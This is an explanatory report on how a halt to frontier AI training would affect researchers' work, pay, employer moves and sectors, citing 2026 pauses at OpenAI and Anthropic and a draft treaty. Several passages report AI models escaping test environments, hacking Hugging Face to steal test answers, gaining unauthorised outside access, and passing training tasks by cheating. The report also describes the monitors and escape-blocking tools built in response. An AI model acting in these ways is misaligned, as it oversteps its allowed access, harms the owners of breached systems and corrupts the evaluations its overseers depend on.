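# AI researcher mobility and talent retention during a frontier training halt

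## What is a frontier training halt, and which researchers would it affect?

A frontier training halt is an agreed or imposed stop to training AI models more capable than the best existing ones. Companies could still sell access to existing models, and the public could still use them.

No long halt has happened. Some companies briefly paused their own training in 2026, and in September of that year the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace. The debate since then has been more about whether a halt is wise and whether China would keep to one than about the people who train the models. Probably fewer than 15,000 people do this work. Employers compete hard for them, and a halt would take away at least part of their work. Some might change companies or countries, and where they ended up would affect which country was ahead when training resumed.

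### How a frontier model is made, and where a halt would cut in

Building a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which engineers train a neural network to predict the next piece of data in an enormous body of text, code and images. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the network's weights, which are numbers that can run into the trillions. A large run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers first do many smaller runs to test changes to the data or the design, then guess which changes will still help at full size.

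The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic checker or another model scores each attempt. Training then strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Current models get much of their skill at long reasoning, and at working alone on a task for hours, from this stage. Alongside training, staff evaluate the model by measuring what it can do and testing whether it would, for example, help someone build a weapon. Deployment means running the finished model for users and watching for misuse.

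A halt would end the pretraining of stronger models. It would also have to end some reinforcement learning, because enough of it can make a pretrained model stronger than the best existing one. A rule that covered only large pretraining runs would leave much of the frontier workforce unaffected. Evaluation and deployment of existing models would continue. Under most designs, so would safety research and work on making existing models cheaper to run. Small experiments are a harder case because they train nothing dangerous themselves, but researchers use them to find the improvements that go into the next big run.

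The definition depends on capability, and nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it. Any real rule would therefore need a stand-in, such as a cap on computing power or tests that trigger a stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed the second approach, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test sets off a pause that other developers join. OpenAI has a one-company version in its safety policy. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the company has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the policy's highest risk tier, until it can build better controls.

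A training halt differs from a stop on deployment. Nolan also describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, which left customers without those models. A training halt would stop researchers' frontier training work but let customers keep the models they already had.

### The forms a halt could take

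For the researchers involved, the most important feature of a halt is who else is still training. A mutual halt binds both the United States and China, while a one-sided halt binds a single country or company. A non-party country is one outside the halt. The table gives inferences about what each arrangement would mean for a researcher who wanted to continue the same work.

| Who stops | Where frontier training continues | What the researcher would have to do |
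|---|---|---|
| One company | At every rival | Change employer |
| All companies in one country | In the other country, and in any capable non-party country | Emigrate, or join a foreign company |
| The United States and China | Only in a non-party country that has the chips and the money | Move to that country |
| Every country able to train such models | Nowhere lawful | Wait, or take up other work |

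The third row is less hypothetical than it may look. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions that the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. So some of the necessary hardware is already outside the US and China, though it is unclear whether any one site could support a frontier run.

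The effect on researchers would also depend on how long the halt lasts. During a stop of a few weeks, an employer would probably keep everyone on full pay, and few people would move house. A stop of several years is long enough for people to build careers elsewhere. It also matters whether anyone knows the end date, since some proposals set a condition instead. In late 2025, for example, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Researchers would then have to guess how long to wait, and more of them may well leave during a two-year halt of unknown length than during a two-year halt with a fixed end.

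Many of the plans under discussion in 2026 would slow frontier AI development without halting it. This is usually called "pacing", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AIs above a set capability level arrive, either in the United States alone or internationally. A halt is the extreme case, in which their arrival is delayed indefinitely. Under milder pacing, most frontier researchers would presumably keep jobs much like their current ones, so evidence about pacing only partly applies to a halt.

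### Who frontier researchers are, and how many

In this report, a frontier researcher is a scientist or engineer whose work directly produces more capable models at one of the few companies able to train them. This includes people who design pretraining runs, prepare the data, build reinforcement-learning tasks or keep the training clusters running. It excludes most of those companies' staff and many researchers who study the safety of finished models, though these safety researchers often know a lot about how their colleagues train models.

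Few organisations train frontier models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI), with smaller groups such as Thinking Machines. In China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The American companies cluster around San Francisco Bay, and the Chinese ones in Beijing and Hangzhou. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so even a halt limited to the United States and China would raise the question of what its large team in Britain could lawfully do. Researchers also do not all share their employer's nationality, since many at American companies took their first degrees in China.

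No company publishes a count of its frontier researchers, and the available numbers all measure something else. Total headcounts run to thousands at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they include sales, legal and policy staff. Author lists on technical papers are a closer measure, but they are very inconsistent. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000, presumably including many who played small parts in the work.

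"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, offers another partial view. A copy of the signatory list from that day, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, has 1,134 signatures, of which 533 are from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI staff, 191 from Google staff, 62 from Meta staff and 18 from others. Because people signed to show agreement, the split reflects opinion inside each company far more than the size of its research team. Google employs many more people than Anthropic but has fewer signatories. The list includes OpenAI's pretraining systems lead and its technical lead for pretraining data, but also a recruiter, an account executive and several product managers. The most common title listed for Anthropic and OpenAI staff, "Member of Technical Staff", could belong to someone on almost any technical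 team.

The available sources are poor and allow only a rough estimate. If each of the five large American companies has 500 to 2,000 people who fit the definition, together they have 2,500 to 10,000. If China has about six comparable developers with 200 to 500 such people each, a range based on DeepSeek's author list, that adds 1,200 to 3,000. The worldwide total is then 3,700 to 13,000. These inputs are guesses, and the range could be wrong at either end, particularly for China, where a large company such as Alibaba may have far more than 500. Still, reasonable assumptions are unlikely to produce a figure in the hundreds of thousands, and the group is small enough that a few hundred departures would matter.

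### The political position, July to November 2026

The employees' statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The number of signatories kept rising, and Willison put it at 1,324 in early August.

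*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the morning of 12 September arguing that the industry had to pace model development. An Anthropic researcher had resigned days earlier with a public warning about the technology. By evening, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the essay's direction. But Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He also ranked the deals that rival governments might reach, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest to get, testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves harder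 still. A full halt would presumably be harder to agree than any of these.

President Trump rejected the argument the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Senator Bernie Sanders, however, was pressing for a forced pause. The Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections may weaken the resistance in Congress, but the president still objects.

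Talks with China began the following week, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for such incidents. It calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which kinds of incident would be covered or what form notice would take. Lim and Kok (2026) explain in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China's government says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures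 that could stop it catching up. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, an analyst they interviewed, expected the alert system to do little to reduce competition.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. None of the agreements so far limits training, and a mutual halt looks unlikely soon. A one-sided halt is easier to imagine, most plausibly at a single company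 after an accident.

### Why it matters where the researchers are

Human capital is economists' term for the skills and knowledge of a country's or company's people. In a halt, a company would keep its chips, its code and the weights of its existing models, but it would keep its human capital only as long as its researchers chose to stay.

Some of what those researchers know is already written down in documents or code. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and from colleagues, and which documents do not fully convey. The standard example is the sociologist Harry Collins's study, in the early 1970s, of British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded using published papers alone, and those that did succeed had contact with people who had already built one. In AI the equivalent might be the ability to tell in the second week of a training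 run whether an odd reading will pass or ruin the model, or to judge which results from small experiments will hold at a thousand times the scale. Some of this knowledge depends on a team working together, so it may be lost if the members scatter to different employers, even if no individual forgets anything.

Tacit knowledge may count for less than it used to. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was producing most of the new code that went into the company's own software. Existing models would stay in use during a halt, so some practical know-how might remain available through them as staff left. It is uncertain how much of the judgement described above the models can supply, and a long halt would be the first real test.

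Governments would care where these researchers were even during a halt. Amodei's argument treats the American lead as time the United States can use for caution. A halt would stop frontier training in both countries, but researchers could still move between them. If several hundred experienced people moved from California to Beijing during a two-year halt, the American lead would be smaller when training resumed than when it stopped, even if neither country had broken the agreement. Movement to a non-party country is a separate concern, because enough experts with enough rented chips could start a frontier project there and largely defeat the purpose of the halt.

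Expectations about where researchers would go would also affect negotiations over a halt. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that fixes it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal. If Chinese officials believed that a halt would bring researchers home, they might think a deal was less likely to keep China in second place. American officials who believed the same thing would have one more reason to refuse the deal.

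## How much of their work would a halt take away?

How much work a halt would take away depends mostly on what the rule forbids. Training record-sized models is only a small part of the work at an AI company, and some of the rest, such as security, becomes more urgent when training stops. A very strict rule, though, might leave thousands of researchers with almost nothing to do.

### Work that would stop, shrink or grow

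The mildest rule is a hold on the largest runs. Companies keep training but postpone the few runs big enough to produce a new best model. A cap on training compute is stricter because it limits every training run to a set number of calculations, but researchers could still look for ways to train a better model within that limit. Adding a research ban to the cap would outlaw that work too.

The table gives rough guesses for a company that still sells its existing models. Inference here means running a finished model to answer requests, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it answers them.

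| Kind of work | Hold on the largest runs | Cap on training compute | Cap plus research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Shrinks; small experiments continue | Turns to efficiency | Nearly stops |
| Reinforcement learning | Shrinks a little | Continues below the cap | Nearly stops for general models |
| Data | Little change | Grows, since better data partly makes up for less compute | Stops for general models, continues for narrow ones |
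| Infrastructure | Little change | Moves from training to inference | Moves to inference and to proving compliance |
| Evaluation | Grows | Grows, then depends on how many new models appear | Grows, then shrinks unless inspectors hire testers |
| Interpretability | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| Security | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| Inference | Grows a little, using spare chips | Grows | Service continues; some efficiency research stops |
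| Products | Little change | Grows | Grows, using existing models |

A compute cap on its own could leave many capability researchers, the people who try to make models more able, busier than before. Companies could no longer improve their models by using more chips, so they would rely on better data and algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap set at a tenth of the compute used for today's best models would no longer keep new models below today's level after about two years. Progress might slow if nobody could test ideas at full scale, but employers would still badly want to keep the people who find such improvements.

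That is why the strictest proposals go after research as well as compute.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Scher and his co-authors wrote their draft treaty for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. The treaty would start with the United States and China, aim to include every other country, and last as long as the danger did, potentially for decades.

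The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. No training run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Some leading models had already used more than that when the team published the draft in November 2025. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty mentions an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵. Models that exist when the treaty begins could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. This limit includes reinforcement learning, so a company could not keep improving an old model by indefinitely adding reinforcement learning.

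Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and could use only techniques on an official whitelist. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university laboratory has, so a frontier researcher used to tens of thousands of chips would have roughly an academic's equipment for work outside monitored data centres.

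Article VIII would change people's jobs the most. It restricts research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cut the compute needed to build it. It also restricts work on spreading training across unmonitored sites and on designing or making better AI chips. An international technical body would sort this research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which governments would have to prevent. Governments also could not fund, host, publish or teach banned research, which would limit what a laid-off researcher could do at a university. According to the commentary, the ban must cover improvements in inference algorithms, so it could include some work on making existing models cheaper to run.

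Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science or robots built for one task, would stay legal, and the draft encourages it. The technical body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations and for products such as self-driving cars.

The draft says less about the researchers themselves, and most of that concerns monitoring them. Article IX proposes that the United States and China interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors inside former AI research organisations. The ban would also cover a researcher who lives in one country, works for a company in another and operates chips in a third. Article X offers asylum and safe passage to anyone who exposes a violation. None of the articles on research promises anyone a job or an income. The commentary concedes that experts "may find themselves unemployed" and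 points to a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 5,000 people would need watching. They added up the contributor lists of six leading models, which came to 2,708 names, and raised the figure to allow for companies that publish no such list. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. As support they cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget.

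No company publishes how its researchers divide among the tasks in the table, so any estimate of the total effect is a guess. A hold on the largest runs might take away the main task of fewer than 10% of frontier researchers. A compute cap might do so for 10 to 30%, mostly specialists in very large runs. A research ban could affect 60 to 80%, since it targets the work that frontier researchers do. Out of 5,000 people, 3,000 to 4,000 would then need another task, which their employers might well find for them.

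### What staff did in the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026. The two episodes are the only direct evidence about what researchers do when that happens.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first shut off research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a limited, safer way to run code fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could restart. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that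 other research and work on customer products also continued.

Few people were probably idle, because the halt itself created work. OpenAI mentions "substantial engineering work" to isolate the environments where models run untrusted code, cut those environments off from the internet and remove shared services that an attacker might exploit. Staff also extended a system that monitors models during training. When it raises its most serious alert, safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Safety and alignment workloads moved into the secured environments first, so capability work presumably waited longest. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI did not say how many people had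 changed tasks.

Anthropic described its staff moves more fully, and most of them came months before its summer pause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start to early April, when the company decided that its models had become a target for well-resourced attackers faster than its defences were improving. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning into safeguards and security. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

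Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, for roughly a month. The people who build those environments lost their usual work, though training did not necessarily stop. Anthropic asked them to spend the time testing and repairing what they had already built, while other teams rebuilt the underlying software. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or tasks a model could pass by cheating.

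The pause came after Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Anthropic says it paused only the higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for those models while it built a tool to block escape attempts. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed.

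On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment projects. If Anthropic has 500 to 2,000 frontier researchers, that is about 5 to 20% of them. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

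Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just reached the natural gap between two pretraining runs. If so, pretraining staff would have had less to do anyway, and we can learn little from the delay about how much work a halt would take away. But a gap between runs would not by itself explain why Anthropic moved 100 people to alignment.

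No public account names anyone who left either company because training had paused. The departures reported in the press had other explanations. OpenAI parted with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a feature summarised by the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military work, and others thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside.

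*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes a researcher whom a halt might have kept rather than driven away. Jacob Coxon, a capability researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May and resigned four months later because he feared the models the company was going to train next. A few quiet resignations over the pauses could still have gone unnoticed.

We can learn little about a long halt from either pause. Both lasted only weeks, pay continued, and everyone expected training to resume, so nobody had to decide whether waiting was worth it. The work would also have run out eventually. Much of the work in August was meant to make training safe to restart, and most of Anthropic's reassigned teams had met their exit criteria within about three months. In a two-year halt, a company could finish its backlog of repairs in the first six months and then have to find other work for its staff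 with no restart in sight.

### Pause roles, and whether researchers can switch

A company could decide in advance what its employees would work on during a halt. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a 2023 forum post, argued that a company would hesitate to pause if it expected its capability staff to revolt or to join a rival that was still training. It recommended early warning, a restructuring plan that managers keep up to date, and paid time off for unhappy employees. One commenter suggested that every employee also have a "pause role", meaning a research project or team they would join if a pause began.

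The same commenter doubted this would be easy. Large parts of big companies rarely change what they work on within days or weeks. Many did so at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they stood to lose much of their profit if they didn't. Planning in detail is also difficult because the useful work depends on what caused the pause. A company needs people who can secure its computers after a break-in, but if a model has been deceiving its testers, the company needs people who can find out why.

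Another commenter thought the problem was smaller than it looked. Software companies reorganise all the time, and the people who run servers or clean data do much the same work whatever the servers and data are for. Researchers would face the biggest change, but there are relatively few of them, and the good ones probably have ideas for safety projects they never got round to.

Events in 2026 mostly support the second commenter, at least for modest numbers. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers in the spring and more than 100 technical staff in the autumn. The spring move was a fairly small change, because a product engineer who joins a security team still writes and repairs software. The change may also be small for reinforcement-learning researchers. OpenAI describes part of its alignment work as improving the models that score behaviour during training, which is close to what these researchers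 already do. The change is probably larger for pretraining specialists, who can measure progress by how well a model predicts its data, while alignment researchers still argue about what to measure. It is too early to tell whether the people Anthropic moved in the autumn will do good alignment work.

The number of people to move is a bigger worry. If a research ban took away the main task of 60 to 80% of frontier researchers, a company with 500 to 2,000 of them would have to find new work for 300 to 1,600 people at about the same time. That is at least twice as many as Anthropic reported moving in either round, and possibly more than ten times as many. Each newcomer would need guidance from the existing safety staff. A third commenter on the 2023 post expected that a company with a large share of its people already in safety could absorb the rest gradually, but that one with a tiny safety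 team could not.

A research ban would limit safety work too. Much of today's alignment work consists of training models in new ways, and under the MIRI draft, an alignment team could not try a new training method in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had whitelisted the method. Interpretability would be less affected because it mostly examines finished models. It would be the more obvious field for displaced pretraining researchers to move into, though they would have to learn it first.

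## Would researchers change labs, change sectors or leave AI?

In a halt, some frontier researchers would take whatever new work their company gave them, and others would look for jobs elsewhere. Much of the existing argument about who would leave assumes that one company stops while its rivals continue.

### Why a company that pauses alone might lose its staff

The 2023 forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a pause could drive capability researchers to rival companies. These researchers tend to have high status and long records at their company, so they can rally colleagues against a decision they dislike. They also have inside knowledge that would speed up a rival. Executives who expect to lose them, and part of the company's lead, therefore have a reason never to pause. A company that paused anyway would end up with fewer capability researchers than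 its rivals, and the pause would be less useful because the departures would help those rivals reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

The post compared the likely backlash to the one in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dispute had nothing to do with stopping training, but it is the best evidence that almost the whole staff of a frontier company can threaten to leave together and get what they demand.

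One reader of the post expected governments to take over the AI companies and make it illegal for researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else. Another thought the post overrated the researchers, arguing that they are scarce mainly because only a few thousand people have ever had large clusters to experiment with. On this view, paying them to sit out a pause would keep their skills off the market only until newcomers learned the same things, and AI that helps to build AI may eventually replace them.

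Little in 2026 suggests that governments are about to do what the first commenter expected. The second commenter's point is stronger than it was in 2023, because Claude now writes most of the new code in Anthropic's own software. But companies probably would not have bid so much for individual researchers in 2025 if newcomers could quickly replace them.

Company leaders broadly accept that pausing alone is risky, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic took the same position when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will not do on its own what the "Pacing the Frontier" statement asks for. The short pauses of 2026 were only a weak test of whether pausing alone is risky.

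The argument holds only if a rival is still training. If a halt binds every frontier company, an unhappy capability researcher at Anthropic cannot resume the same work by moving to OpenAI. Executives would then have less to fear from pausing, because rivals that hired their staff could not immediately use them to pull ahead. Companies might still hire rivals' researchers to prepare for the restart, especially if everyone knew the date. If the halt bound only American companies, they would again risk losing researchers to rivals still training in other countries.

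### What researchers earn, and what a halt would do to it

Technology start-ups usually pay people a cash salary plus equity that vests, meaning that employees earn it in instalments by staying, as Lessin explains in *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It*. Early employees mostly get options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and later ones get restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest. If a halt pushed the share price below an option's fixed price, the option would be worth little unless the share price recovered, but a stock unit would still be worth as much as a share.

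The people a halt would affect can receive equity worth far more than their salaries. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 drove packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some also got favourable vesting schedules. Across all jobs at OpenAI, stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

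Until recently these shares were getting easier to sell. In June, Fortune (2026) described competition for Anthropic shares on the secondary market, where holders of private stock sell to other investors, as "rabid". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is an application to list the company on Nasdaq. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, going public could let some employees sell shares they have earned.

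A halt would threaten this value, but probably not destroy it. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but investors are paying for growth. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if this fails. That warning applies most directly to a company that stops alone, because its customers would move to rivals with better models. In a mutual halt, no company would have a better model to offer, and all of them would save money on training. As a guess, frontier companies' shares might keep 30 to 70% of their value in a two-year mutual halt, while shares in a company that stopped alone for two years might keep 10 to 40%.

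Whether a researcher would earn more by moving to a rival can depend on how much value their equity keeps. Suppose a researcher earns $0.5 million a year in cash and has an $8 million equity grant that vests evenly over four years. Staying two more years would bring $1 million in cash, plus equity worth $4 million if it keeps its full value. A rival offering $1.5 million a year in cash would pay $3 million over the same period, which is more only if the equity keeps less than half its value.

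| Share of value the equity keeps (*k*) | Two more years at the present company | Two years at the rival | Better on money alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5m | $3m | Stay |
| 0.75 | $4m | $3m | Stay |
| 0.5 | $3m | $3m | No difference |
| 0.25 | $2m | $3m | Leave |
| 0 | $1m | $3m | Leave |

The rival might offer the same mix of cash and equity instead of cash alone. If only the researcher's own company has stopped, the rival's equity keeps its full value, and the researcher gains by moving whenever *k* is below 1. If every company has stopped, the rival's equity has fallen by about as much, and the researcher gains nothing by moving. In a mutual halt, the tempting offers would therefore come from employers who pay in cash or whose shares do not depend on AI. There may be fewer employers with such shares than it seems, because Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is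 tied to expectations about AI.

The example leaves out tax, risk and the chance that share prices recover. A recovery could matter a lot because an $8 million grant issued after the price has halved contains twice as many shares as one issued before. A researcher who expects training to restart could therefore gain by resigning and taking a new grant from a competitor. A company could stop this by issuing new grants to its own staff at the lower price, though its other shareholders would bear the cost.

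Researchers also choose employers for the compute and models they can work with, and a halt would change both. Frontier companies would still have the most chips, and a compute cap would free many of those chips for small experiments, so the companies might offer each researcher more compute than before. Under a research ban, however, researchers could not use the chips for the experiments they cared about most. Staff would still get early access to their company's strongest unreleased models, which few other employers could offer, but this access would become less appealing as the models aged. Wherever the halt applied, researchers would also lose the chance to build the next record-setting model, which is why some of them took the job.

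### How often researchers already move

Frontier researchers change employers often even without a halt, so a halt would have to push departures well above the usual rate to make much difference. The venture-capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through online profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, roughly 10 to 20% leave each year. SignalFire also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and about eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, as the reverse. These estimates come from an investor, cover more than frontier researchers, and rely mostly on data from before the biggest pay offers of 2025.

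The best-known recent moves were to OpenAI and Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold protein-structure project and shared a Nobel Prize for it, announced in the same week of June 2026 that they were leaving Google. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shazeer was going to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic. A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic's pretraining team.

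*As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google's models no longer held the top places in public rankings at the time, and that the company was releasing new ones more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August Google was restructuring DeepMind and Hassabis had stepped down as its chief executive. It is unclear whether people left because the models were behind or the models fell behind because people left, but probably both happened. If researchers do move toward whoever is ahead, a company that stopped training alone for a year would be in a worse position than Google, which never stopped.

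Shazeer's career also suggests that an ambitious researcher may leave a cautious employer. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 recounts in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) that he left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped to build, and founded Character.AI. Google brought him back in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, and he left again less than two years later.

Others leave to found new companies, and some of them soon return. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in 2025 with several former colleagues. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, were back at OpenAI by January 2026. During a halt, researchers would probably keep making such moves but have less reason to choose one frontier company over another.

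### Where else they could go

The easiest move would be to **AI products**. Businesses would still want to use today's models, and companies that could no longer compete by training better ones would compete on the products they built around the existing models. Many researchers could make this move without changing employer. They would still work with AI but gradually lose practice at training models, and some would find the work dull.

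**Chip companies** would suit the smaller group of researchers who write the low-level code that makes models run fast. Google engineers have founded several chip start-ups over the past decade, so the move has precedent. But a halt would reduce demand for training chips, and a treaty like the one MIRI has proposed would also restrict work on better AI chips. Chip companies would probably hire mainly for inference.

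**Robotics** can use people who know reinforcement learning or how to train large models on video. Robots built for a single task would remain legal even under the MIRI draft, but some robotics companies want one general model that can control any machine, and a strict research ban might cover such a model too. The field already attracts investment and AI researchers. It could probably hire hundreds of people, and perhaps more in China, where many of the world's robots are made.

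**AI for science** is one of the more attractive options for researchers who want to work on something important. Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to discover new materials with AI, starting with $300 million from investors. The MIRI draft encourages this sort of narrow research. Jumper moved in the opposite direction, from a celebrated scientific project to a company best known for general models, so even a researcher with an outstanding record in AI for science may see more promise in general systems. A research ban would stop work on general systems, which might send some researchers back to AI for science.

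**Quantitative finance** is the closest real match for the cash-paying rival in the example. Trading firms use large amounts of data to predict prices, pay big cash bonuses, and have hired physicists after projects were cancelled. They have been interested in AI talent for years, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. The best-known firms have at most a few thousand employees each, so they could hire the strongest mathematicians and engineers but only a small part of the workforce.

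**Universities** offer freedom and students, but a fraction of the pay and very little compute. A professor on $0.2 million a year earns $0.4 million over two years, less than the researcher in the example would get in salary alone if the equity became worthless. In 2022, before industry pay rose so high, about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada already took jobs in industry and about 20% went into academia, according to Stanford's AI Index. Universities might do better with people who have sold their shares and no longer need the salary.

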